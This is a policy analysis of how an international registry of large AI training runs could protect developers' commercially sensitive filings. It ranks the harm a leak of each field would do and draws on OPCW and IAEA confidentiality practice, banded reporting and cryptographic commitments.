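# Protecting commercially sensitive AI training disclosures held by an international registry

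## What the registry would hold and who would file

The proposed international AI training registry would collect reports on companies' largest training runs, the computations used to build AI systems. Each report, or filing, would describe one run, whether planned, under way or finished. Member states, the governments that joined the agreement behind the registry, would use the filings to learn who is building powerful systems and to check that everyone keeps to agreed limits.

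Much of the information that makes a filing useful to governments is also valuable to competitors. A rival would like to know how much computing power a developer (the organisation that trains the model) can use, how it designs its models and when the next one is due. Lawyers call such material confidential business information, meaning facts whose secrecy gives a firm a commercial advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its plan.

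### Training runs and compute thresholds

A current AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the target and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Scher and colleagues define the term broadly, as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, so it covers both the first, very large round of training (pre-training) and the later rounds that adapt the model to particular uses.

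Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work; FLOP per second, usually written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a machine. A developer can estimate the total before it starts:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × running time

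Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second at the precision common in training. If we assume for illustration that it reaches 40% of that peak, one H100 performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. At that rate, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,500 H100s, and one of 10^22 FLOP would need three or four.

Most proposals would require developers to report training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, measured in FLOP, which spares small projects. Governments mainly want to know about dangerous capabilities, but as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. Compute can be estimated before training starts. It also tends to rise with capability, a regularity that researchers call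 scaling laws, and it depends on expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain, which outsiders might be able to count.

A compute threshold is still only a proxy, and it becomes outdated. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, found plans to revisit the threshold every year and one argument for doing so every couple of months. The alternatives also have problems. For instance, there is no standard measure of data quality, and capabilities are hard to predict.

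The compute threshold determines who has to file. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. International proposals generally use lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list figures from 10^21 to 10^25. By the arithmetic above, a single H100 passes 10^21 FLOP in about a month. A registry with that threshold would receive filings from university groups and start-ups, while one with a threshold of 10^26 would receive them from a handful of very large companies.

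### What national proposals would collect

The idea began as a national one. In July 2023, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that each government require developers to describe the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models. Developers would keep the models and data files. They would disclose the descriptions only to the government, under confidentiality duties that protect trade secrets. The commentary contrasted this with the public database in the EU's draft law at the time. To enforce registration, it called for governments to outlaw the use of unregistered models.

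A year later McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, turned that outline into a list of fields. Their registry is also national, and developers would file before releasing a model to the public rather than before training it. The group reasoned that earlier filings would be less reliable and would burden laboratories with reports on models they never release. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year.

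The report advises governments against demanding detailed hardware inventories, because the location of a data centre is useful to a saboteur and the make-up of a cluster is useful to a hacker. It recommends asking instead for the combined speed of the machines and the name of any cloud provider, and recommends less strongly asking for the number and type of chips. For architecture, meaning the internal design of the model, it recommends enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones but too little for anyone to rebuild it, though that line is hard to draw in practice.

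The timing of a developer's work can be as revealing as the design of its models. McKernon and colleagues ask only for the date of release, but in September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed quarterly reports that would include activities planned for the next six months.

### What international proposals would collect

In Belfield's version, companies would notify their own governments before a large training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes. The agency might need much less than the full filings, since its task would be to check the national regulators.

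Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would require far more disclosure. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require governments to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. Each report would go to the treaty's technical body and include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body could also demand checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. But staff could review the code and data on site, under supervision and with their access logged, so the body would not need to store much of what it reviewed.

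The table sets this treaty beside the two national proposals.

| Field | Hadfield and colleagues (national) | McKernon and colleagues (national) | Scher and colleagues (international) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Identity of whoever registers | Legal name, registration number, address, contacts | No separate field; the government files |
| Training compute | One possible measure of size | Total FLOP, later training included, to within 10% | Estimated total FLOP |
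| Chips and location | None listed | Combined speed, cloud provider; chip count and type if possible | Separate rules on monitored facilities |
| Architecture | Description of size and training methods | General type, layers, main innovations, parameter count | All training code |
| Training data | Description | Amount to within 5%, and broad types | All training data |
| Dates | None listed | Date of release | No date field, but the report must precede the run |
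| Safety tests | Known capabilities | Methods and results of the developer's own tests | Model checkpoints on request |

None of the three has explicit fields for the start and end of a run, but a requirement to report a run before it begins still reveals roughly when it starts.

Other international plans vary in how much they would put on file. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which five include reporting of compute use, four include approval by an authority before training, and seven include a registry of where AI chips are. A chip registry differs from a registry of training runs because it records hardware and not how it is used. Several of the plans contain both, and a reader with access to both would learn more than either reveals alone.

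### Whether such a registry exists

As of mid-October 2026 there was no international registry of training runs, though there were national registers. McKernon and colleagues describe one that China announced in 2021. Providers of certain algorithms must report to it, but their entries go to one government.

Interest in an international body was growing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Indian Express' opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, which describes them as the only two countries with genuine capability at the frontier. At the UN Security Council, the US president's science adviser,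 Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI altogether. On 13 October, in an open letter covered by CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, some 400 scientists asked for a body with its own registry, which would record security incidents rather than training runs.

Washington and Beijing had scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. A training registry is very unlikely to be operating in December 2026, because governments would have had to agree on one, fund it and staff it within about two months, over the stated objection of the country with the leading developers.

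### Two routes for a filing

A developer can file with an international registry through the home state or directly. The home state is the one with jurisdiction over the developer or over the data centre where the training run takes place. Its national authority, the office that collects declarations from firms, would receive the filing and pass it to the registry's secretariat, the permanent staff who check filings and keep the database. Under direct reporting, the developer would send the filing to the secretariat itself.

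| Route | Path | Who could see the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Through the home state | Developer → national authority → secretariat → member states, where the rules allow | Home-state officials see the original; the secretariat and other member states see what the home state passes on |
| Direct | Developer → secretariat → member states, where the rules allow | The secretariat sees the original; the home state and other member states see what the registry's rules give them |

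The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues follows the first route, and it shows how many parties could end up reading a filing. The technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run in writing at the training site. A French developer's plans would go from Paris to the secretariat and then to Washington and Beijing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise treats the government as the party that must prove its compliance. A home state could remove or blur sensitive details before passing a filing on, a practice known as national redaction, but it could also use that power to hide things.

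Direct reporting has received less attention. McKernon and colleagues come closest to proposing it. They suggest that nations might eventually adopt one international registry, so that a single registration counts in many countries, but they do not say who would run it or who could read it. Direct reporting would bypass governments, but a home state with its own reporting law could still demand the same facts separately.

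Some parties would see a developer's information whichever filing route is used. If the developer rents its computing, its cloud provider already knows which chips it uses and when. At the secretariat, technicians as well as analysts could see the filing. More than one government may also be involved, since a company based in one country and training in another answers to both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out one large run. If those sites were in different countries, each host government could claim a right to the filing.

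### The chemical and nuclear inspectorates

With no AI registry to study, the natural place to look is two organisations that have handled industrial secrets for decades.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Governments declare which plants on their territory work with certain chemicals, including ordinary commercial factories, and OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations.

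The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and verifies that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It does most of this checking, known as safeguards, under agreements tied to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its main response to apparent violations is to report them to the UN Security Council, leaving enforcement to states.

Writers on AI treaties already draw on both. Belfield finds the nuclear analogy appealing because the largest training runs, like nuclear programmes, need huge, visible facilities and equipment from very few suppliers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that governments accepted unprecedented control through IAEA inspections because they strongly feared nuclear war, a motive that may or may not carry over to AI. The resemblance is more specific for confidentiality.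 Each inspectorate collects facts about commercial plants that a competitor would pay for, employs people from countries that distrust one another, and follows written rules on who may see what.

The comparison is limited in two ways. An inspector who learns how many tonnes of a chemical a factory produced has information useful to a competitor, but does not have the factory. A complete copy of training code, however, is as usable as the original. Both inspectorates also usually receive their declarations from governments, so their record is a good guide to filing through a home state but a much weaker guide to direct reporting by companies.

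## Estimating the damage from a leak, field by field

The harm from a leaked filing depends on who reads it, how soon, and how much the reader already knew. A rival government would want to know the same things as a competitor, and also how much computing power another country can use and where.

Take a hypothetical run. A developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, slightly above that of an H100. On average the chips achieve 40% of their peak. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

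100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

### Compute

A competitor could use the total to roughly estimate the developer's costs. This run takes 216 million chip-hours, which would cost $432 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, adds that competitors could gain some insight into how well the model will perform.

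If the filing also gives the number of chips and the dates, a reader can work out the developer's utilisation rate, which the developer never reported. At full speed, 100,000 such chips could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The reported total of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP is 40% of that. Even if the reported total were accurate only to within 10%, the reader could place the rate between 36% and 44%.

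Utilisation measures how well a developer's engineers keep thousands of chips busy while the chips exchange data. Raising it from 40% to 50% gets a quarter more computing from the same hardware. One such figure has already leaked. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Elon Musk's company xAI was achieving about 11% on roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips, according to a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, relays the same reporting and gives 43–46% for Meta and Google, which suggests that 40% is a realistic assumption for the hypothetical run.

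These figures are second-hand, and xAI's covers only a few weeks, but they show why the rate matters. At 11%, 500,000 chips do the work of about 137,500 chips at 40%. Anyone who counted xAI's chips and assumed ordinary efficiency would have overestimated its usable computing power more than threefold. Competitors and foreign intelligence agencies would want to correct that mistake.

Developers near the frontier publish little about their training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run of their flagship model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had published a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP the year before and then stopped. The developers whose models probably used the most compute, according to estimates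 from the research organisation Epoch, disclosed the least.

Outsiders can still estimate undisclosed training compute fairly closely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed its hardware and the length of its final training run but not the total compute. A reader can estimate the total by multiplying the hardware's peak speed by the length of the run and a guessed utilisation rate. If the guess ranges from 30% to 50%, the highest estimate is less than twice the lowest.

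An outsider who knows a cluster's power supply can also estimate how many chips it has. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the hypothetical cluster needs about 140 megawatts. Belfield points out that satellite images often show gas turbines on the site or a connection to a nearby power station. He also argues that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, so the location of the largest runs will become increasingly obvious. An outsider cannot easily see which model a cluster is training at a given moment, but a filing would reveal it.

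The total for a finished run loses its value quickly, because later runs are usually larger. The number of chips stays useful longer, probably for as long as the chips remain in service. The chip count matters most to a rival government trying to judge what another country could train next.

### Architecture

A general description of a model's architecture reveals little, since most large language models are variations on one published design, the transformer. The number of parameters is more informative, because a reader can estimate from it how much data the developer used.

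Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust it. This gives a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the filing for the hypothetical run lists 10^12 parameters. Dividing 3.1 × 10^26 by 6 × 10^12 gives about 5.2 × 10^13, or 52 trillion, training tokens. Only five of the 13 companies in the index disclosed the size of their training data. A reader of the leaked filing could also work out that the developer used about 52 tokens per parameter. That ratio is partly a commercial choice, since a smaller model trained on more data costs less to run for customers.

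The formula works best for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which passes each token through only some of the parameters, so the formula must use the number of active parameters. If a tenth of the 10^12 were active, the same compute would correspond to about 520 trillion tokens, and a reader who used the full parameter count would underestimate the tokens by a factor of ten.

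Other features of modern training weaken the estimate. The formula leaves out some of the extra work that long texts require, and it counts a text again each time the developer reuses it, so it does not show how much distinct data the developer owns. It also fits pre-training better than reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates many attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones. Generating an attempt takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. If a filing combined all the stages in one total, a reader who applied the formula to it would therefore get a misleading estimate.

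How much of a model's architecture is already public varies widely between companies. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI withheld even basic facts such as their model's size and components. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an account of the index by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4 and Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5. Yet Meta and four other companies in the index released the weights (the final parameter values) of their flagship models, and anyone who downloads the weights can examine the architecture.

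A model's weights do not show how the developer trained it. Only IBM released code that others could use to train its model, so for most companies the training method is better hidden than the architecture, and probably more valuable. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of why some models outperform others, found that among smaller models some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. A less efficient developer would gain a great deal from a description of its rival's methods, as would a government whose companies cannot buy enough advanced chips.

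General progress eventually makes such secrets worthless. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight or nine months, a technique that halves the compute would keep its advantage for that long. A tenfold saving would last 27 to 30 months, and the full 61-fold gap, which presumably comes from many techniques, about four years. These estimates are rough, because rivals sometimes discover a particular technique, or hire someone who knows it, much sooner.

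### Schedule

If the hypothetical run starts on 1 March, it ends on 30 May. The developer then needs time to adapt and test the model, so a competitor that saw the filing in advance would have at least three months' notice of a major release. The competitor could bring forward its own launch or cut prices before the new model arrived. Belfield reports that companies may worry about this, and that competition policy sometimes treats release dates as sensitive commercial information.

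Hostile governments could use the dates differently. Finished weights first exist when a run ends, so a spy agency that knew the end date would know when there is something to steal. A saboteur would be more interested in the weeks before, when an interruption would waste expensive computing time. Both would benefit from knowing the site as well.

Most of this value disappears on the day of release. The developer could lose its head start if the filing leaked in February, but a competitor would learn little from a leak in December beyond how long the developer takes to go from training to launch. A registry that requires reports before training therefore holds filings when they are most sensitive.

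Some information about schedules is public. Nine of the 13 companies in the index published a roadmap of coming models, features or products. But a roadmap is partly a marketing document, and the company can keep it vague, leaving out when a particular run starts or how large it is. Sharing dates more widely would also have benefits. Belfield argues that public testing institutes could reserve staff for a new model, and that schools and job centres could prepare for its effects. He leaves open whether those benefits outweigh the commercial cost of publication.

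### What a series of filings gives away

The estimates of utilisation and training data are examples of collateral inference, which means working out an unreported secret from reported facts. A single filing allows some of this, but a series of filings allows much more. Daley (2026) explains why in *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article for the security-policy site War on the Rocks. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow monitoring of it. Even if each report contained only a summary, a sequence of reports could show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments.

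Suppose each report gives only the developer's name, the start date and the fact that the run is above the threshold. A reader sees forty reports from one developer in April, none in May and one in June. The developer has plausibly tried out designs on small models, chosen one and begun training its next flagship. If the same pattern came before the last two releases, the reader can reasonably guess when the next one will come.

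The threshold determines how much of this rhythm a reader sees. The hypothetical cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so it passes 10^22 FLOP in about four minutes, 10^24 in about seven hours and 10^26 in about 29 days. A registry would receive reports on almost every serious experiment at such a laboratory if its threshold were 10^22, but on only the few largest runs if it were 10^26. Low thresholds make it harder to hide a dangerous run but expose far more of a developer's ordinary research.

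Daley adds that a reader can combine the reports with other evidence, including power consumption, satellite images, job advertisements, scientific publications and chip movements. Records of when chips were available or out of service could show how reliable a country's computing is. The danger also grows over time because a government that keeps the data can analyse it again with better AI. A developer deciding whether a field is harmless has to consider what someone might infer from it in five years.

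### Proving compliance without exposing weakness

Governments have faced a version of this problem in arms control for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating without revealing so much to the other side that the monitored state becomes less safe. Often no level of monitoring does both.

In their formal model, one state might arm secretly and another might respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. An agreement spares both sides the losses from conflict, and the monitoring state can use part of that gain to reward compliance. The reward deters cheating only if exposure is likely enough, because a cheating state loses it only if caught. Monitoring makes exposure more likely, but it can also leave the monitored state worse off if conflict comes anyway, because the other side has learned where it is weak.

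The historical cases follow the same pattern. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Coe and Vaynman note that voluntary reports may also allow unintended inferences.

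If the developer in the hypothetical run filed only its total of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the registry's secretariat could not tell whether the figure was true. With the number of chips and the dates, it could check whether the total was physically possible and the implied utilisation plausible. But anyone else who obtained the filing could do the same calculation and learn how efficient the developer is. A government whose companies own many chips but use them inefficiently, as xAI reportedly did, might prefer rivals to keep overestimating its capabilities.

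Daley builds on this argument by proposing a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the compliance signal from the secret, and the monitored party should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. In the example, the signal is that the declared total is correct, and the secret is the 40%. The system's designers would have to state in advance what else each report could reveal, then test how much a determined reader could extract from repeated reports and outside data.

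It is not yet clear that anyone can build such a system. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he regards success against a hostile state as conjecture. Filterability also would not restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. He also warns of a vicious circle in which states report less because they fear inference, compliance becomes harder to confirm, and the resulting doubt leads to demands for more intrusive monitoring.

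### Whether a rival could use the data

Most of a filing would arguably be of little use to a competitor. A company that learns a rival used 100,000 chips for a training run would still need to obtain the chips to match it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute. If scale matters that much, the leading developers' main advantage is that they spend more, which their competitors already know. IBM and Writer have published both the compute and the costs of their models.

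The study supports this view less than it first appears to. It measures performance only on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and finds that differences between companies' methods explain 14–18% of the variation across the models it covers. When two developers have similar amounts of compute, scale cannot explain why one is ahead, so those methods matter more. The closest competitors therefore have the most to gain from a leak.

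The example of IBM and Writer is also weak evidence about the frontier. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million and Writer put its own at $7–8 million, each a small fraction of the $432 million in the hypothetical run. The two companies may have had less to lose by publishing than a frontier developer would.

Secrecy does not prove that a fact is valuable. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, a reason unrelated to competition. They also conclude that much of the variation in disclosure comes from companies' own choices rather than pressures they all face. A registry should therefore be sceptical of a developer that labels its whole filing confidential.

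The opposing view is therefore right about the total compute of finished runs, which outsiders can often estimate and which is soon out of date. It is much less convincing for training methods and unannounced plans. It also doesn't account for combinations of fields. Chip numbers, dates and total compute may each look harmless to an official who reviews them one at a time, but be more damaging if leaked together.

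### Fields ranked by harm

The ranking below assumes that a competitor or hostile government obtains one filing from a leading developer before the model's release. It is a judgement based on what the recipient gains, how long the information stays useful and how much is already known. It starts with the code, data and checkpoints that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body examine, because a copy would let a rival skip much of the work. Security arrangements come next, since knowing their weak points could help someone steal the model. A rival government would probably rank the number of chips above the planned dates, because a country's computing capacity matters for longer than any single release.

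| Rank | Field | What the reader gains | How long it stays useful | What is already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training code, data and checkpoints | Material to reuse directly | Until better models replace it | Very little; only IBM released full training code |
| 2 | Security arrangements and exact site | Help with theft or sabotage | Until the developer changes them; years for the site | Large sites are visible; 8 of 13 companies outline their protection against theft |
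| 3 | Detailed architecture and training methods | The same performance for less compute | About eight months to four years | Architecture of open-weight models; few full methods |
| 4 | Planned dates | Time to respond to a release or prepare an attack | Until release | General roadmaps from 9 of 13 companies |
| 5 | Number and type of chips, with dates and total compute | Utilisation and national capacity | Probably several years | Some chip counts; utilisation rarely |
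| 6 | Number of parameters, with total compute | Approximate amount of training data and running costs | About one generation of models | Mainly open-weight models |
| 7 | Total compute alone | Approximate cost and performance | Months | Outside estimates for many models |
| 8 | Names of the developer and cloud provider | Very little | Not applicable | 9 of 13 companies name their provider |

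## Collecting less in the first place

A leak can expose only what the registry holds, so the simplest protection is to ask for less. The OPCW and IAEA inspectorates both work under such a rule. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, obliges the organisation to require "only the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the standard text for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sets nearly the same limit and repeats it for information about individual facilities.

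The chemical weapons rule also bars inspectors, after the request, from recording things they come across by chance that have no bearing on compliance. They must take as little confidential information as possible away from a plant, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

The minimum information a registry needs depends on its purpose. A registry that only shows who is training large models needs far less than one that enforces a ban. Governments also disagree about what the minimum is. In a letter published as the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran complained that the agency's reports on its nuclear programme contained detail that nobody required. Iran had its own reasons to want shorter reports, but the wording of the rule does not make clear who was right.

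The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under its *Transparency Chapter*, developers document a model when they release it and keep the documentation themselves. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can ask for particular items, but each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. An international registry could require a short initial filing, leave all other documentation with developers, and request items from it under the same conditions.

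### What each field is for

To apply the rule to an AI filing, the registry's designers would have to ask, for each field, what the secretariat couldn't do without it. The table gives one set of answers, assuming the registry applies rules above certain compute thresholds and can send inspectors.

| Field | What the registry would use it for | Least it needs on file |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | Knowing whom to question | The name and a contact |
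| Total compute | Deciding which rules apply | A band whose edges match the rules |
| Number and type of chips | Checking that the total is plausible | A band, with the exact figure sealed |
| Site | Arranging inspections | The country, with the address on request |
| Dates | Confirming advance notice, timing inspections | The quarter of the year |
| Architecture and parameters | Matching a released model to its filing | A general description |
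| Code, data and checkpoints | Settling doubts about a run | A hash, with the originals on site |
| Safety tests | Judging whether the model is dangerous | Results, without the full test methods |

The case for including architecture in the filing is the weakest, since no compute limit depends on it. There is a strong case for including safety results, because governments cannot respond to a dangerous capability they do not know about. The number of chips is the hardest item to decide on, since the secretariat and a rival would both use it to work out utilisation.

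### Bands instead of exact figures

The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses bands for commercial production of Schedule 3 chemicals, which could serve as weapons or ingredients for weapons but which industry also makes in bulk. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, governments declare a plant site's annual production of each chemical in one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000.

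The 200-tonne boundary matches the threshold for routine inspections, which cover only sites that produce more than that. The OPCW does not need to know whether a site made 300 tonnes or 900 to decide whether it can inspect. Other governments can request a list of sites, but it omits current production amounts.

An AI registry could ask for total compute in tenfold bands and dates by quarter. The next table applies this to the hypothetical run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which used 100,000 chips from 1 March to 30 May.

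| What a rival wants to know | From an exact filing | From a banded filing |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP |
| Cost, at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour | $432 million | $139 million to $1.4 billion |
| Training tokens, if it knows the model has 10^12 parameters | 52 trillion | 17 to 167 trillion |
| Utilisation, if it knows the chips and exact dates | 40% | 13% to 100% |
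| Start of the run | 1 March | January to March |

The rival can no longer tell an efficient developer from an inefficient one, but the secretariat can no longer check the filing properly either. A run that starts in the first quarter and ends in the second could last up to 181 days. In that time the cluster could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is still within the declared band. The developer could therefore train two 90-day models of the same size, declare only one, and still match its filing.

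Developers could also understate their compute to move into a lower band. If one band ended at 10^26 FLOP, a developer whose run used 1.2 × 10^26 would have to understate it by only about 17%. If a rule applied at 3 × 10^26, in the middle of a band, the secretariat could not tell from a filing in that band whether the rule covered the run. Bands are safest when each edge matches a rule's threshold and someone can check the exact figure for any run near an edge.

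Cloud providers could do some of that checking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which a developer gives notice of a large run and its computing provider verifies the notice before granting access to the chips. The provider could confirm the band without passing on its records, but this would not help when the developer owns the data centre.

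One precise figure can also help a reader estimate values that other fields give only as ranges. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* gives the AI Office a model's training compute to at least two significant figures, but gives national authorities only the order of magnitude. National authorities also receive the length of training only as a range, such as one to three months. But both they and the AI Office receive the energy used for training to two significant figures.

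At 140 megawatts, the hypothetical run would use about 302,000 megawatt-hours. A reader who knows that each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts can calculate that this is about 216 million chip-hours. If the reader also knows the type of chip and guesses a utilisation of 30% to 50%, they can estimate the total at 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The energy figure therefore lets the reader narrow a tenfold band to a range of less than a factor of two.

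The date a filing arrives can also reveal the schedule, whatever the form contains. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly avoids this by collecting plans for a whole year at least 60 days before the year begins. However, governments must declare later additions at least five days before the activity starts. AI developers change their plans more often than chemical plant operators do, so many of their filings might be late additions.

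### Sealed commitments

If a developer reports a band, the secretariat never receives the exact figure. A cryptographic commitment would let the developer fix that figure now and reveal it only if a dispute arises. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always produces the same string, and changing one digit changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files that produce the same string.

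The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes the full record of the run in a fixed format.
2. It generates a long random value and keeps it secret.
3. It hashes the record and the random value together, and files the resulting string alongside the bands.
4. In a dispute, it hands over the record and the random value. The secretariat hashes them again and checks that the result matches the string on file.

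Without the random value, a rival that obtained the string could work out the record's contents by guessing. Suppose the record contains the total compute to two significant figures within a known band (90 possibilities), the number of chips to the nearest thousand up to 500,000 (500), the start date (365) and the length of the run up to 200 days (200). That makes about 3.3 billion combinations. A single modern graphics processor can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes per second, so the rival could test them all against the string within seconds.

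A 256-bit random value gives each plausible record about 10^77 possible strings, too many for anyone to try. The developer must use a new value for every record. It could also seal each field separately, so that a dispute about chips did not expose the architecture. Each field would then need its own random value, because opening one field would reveal a shared value and let the secretariat guess the others.

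A matching hash proves only that the developer has not changed the record since filing it, not that the record was true. A cheating developer could file a false record, file two versions and later open whichever suited it, or claim to have lost the random value. The registry would need to accept only one commitment per run and treat a failure to open it as a violation.

Commitments also expose the timing of training runs, because a rival could count the strings filed each month without reading any of them. A developer could avoid this by filing one string every month to cover all its runs, even if it had none.

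The nearest treaty practice is the IAEA's mailbox declaration. *Enhancing Research Reactor Safeguards Through the Use of Mailbox Declarations* (Milojevich, Creasy and Martinson) describes it as a secure store for an operator's data. Neither the operator nor the agency can change or remove an entry once it is stored. The IAEA uses mailboxes at some enrichment plants, fuel factories and power reactors. Unlike a hash, a mailbox contains the data itself, which inspectors can read.

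An unalterable record deters cheating only if someone checks that it is accurate. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, explain how this works at an enrichment plant. The operator declares its uranium cylinders in a "mailbox" every day and agrees to keep each one on site for a set period. Inspectors arrive at random, open the mailbox, then weigh and sample some of the cylinders. The operator has to hold the cylinders longer if there are fewer visits. In the paper's calculations, the holding period is 32 days with six visits a year and 11 days with 18.

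They also calculated the chance of catching an operator who secretly processes undeclared uranium on 19 of the 351 days available. With 13 random visits a year, it is slightly better than even:

1 − (1 − 19/351)^13 ≈ 0.51

A registry could also open a random sample of sealed records instead of waiting for a dispute. If a developer filed 40 records in a year and falsified two, the secretariat would have to open 12 for a slightly better than even chance of picking at least one false record. Most of the opened records would be accurate, so the registry would give up part of the secrecy that commitments provide.

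The secretariat would also need evidence to check the records against. Inspectors can weigh a uranium cylinder, but a finished training run leaves only logs, checkpoints and electricity bills, which the developer would have to preserve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an experimental protocol for verifying "training transcripts", records of how a developer trained a model. With a detailed enough transcript, a checker could repeat part of the run and compare the results, but would need the code and data to do so. Developers would be especially reluctant to send these to a registry.

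### Records that stay on site

Both treaty systems let inspectors examine sensitive material without taking it away. Under the OPCW annex, photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one facility may stay there under lock and key. If a state asks, the IAEA must be prepared to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises. Iran's agreement, quoted in its letter to the IAEA, also requires that the information remain readily available for further examination.

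The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow on-site review of training code and data, and sealed commitments could make that review more reliable. At the start of a run, the developer would file a hash of its code and training data and keep copies in a locked room at the data centre, on computers with no network connection. Visiting inspectors would hash the copies to confirm that nobody had altered them, read what they needed, and leave with only a written finding.

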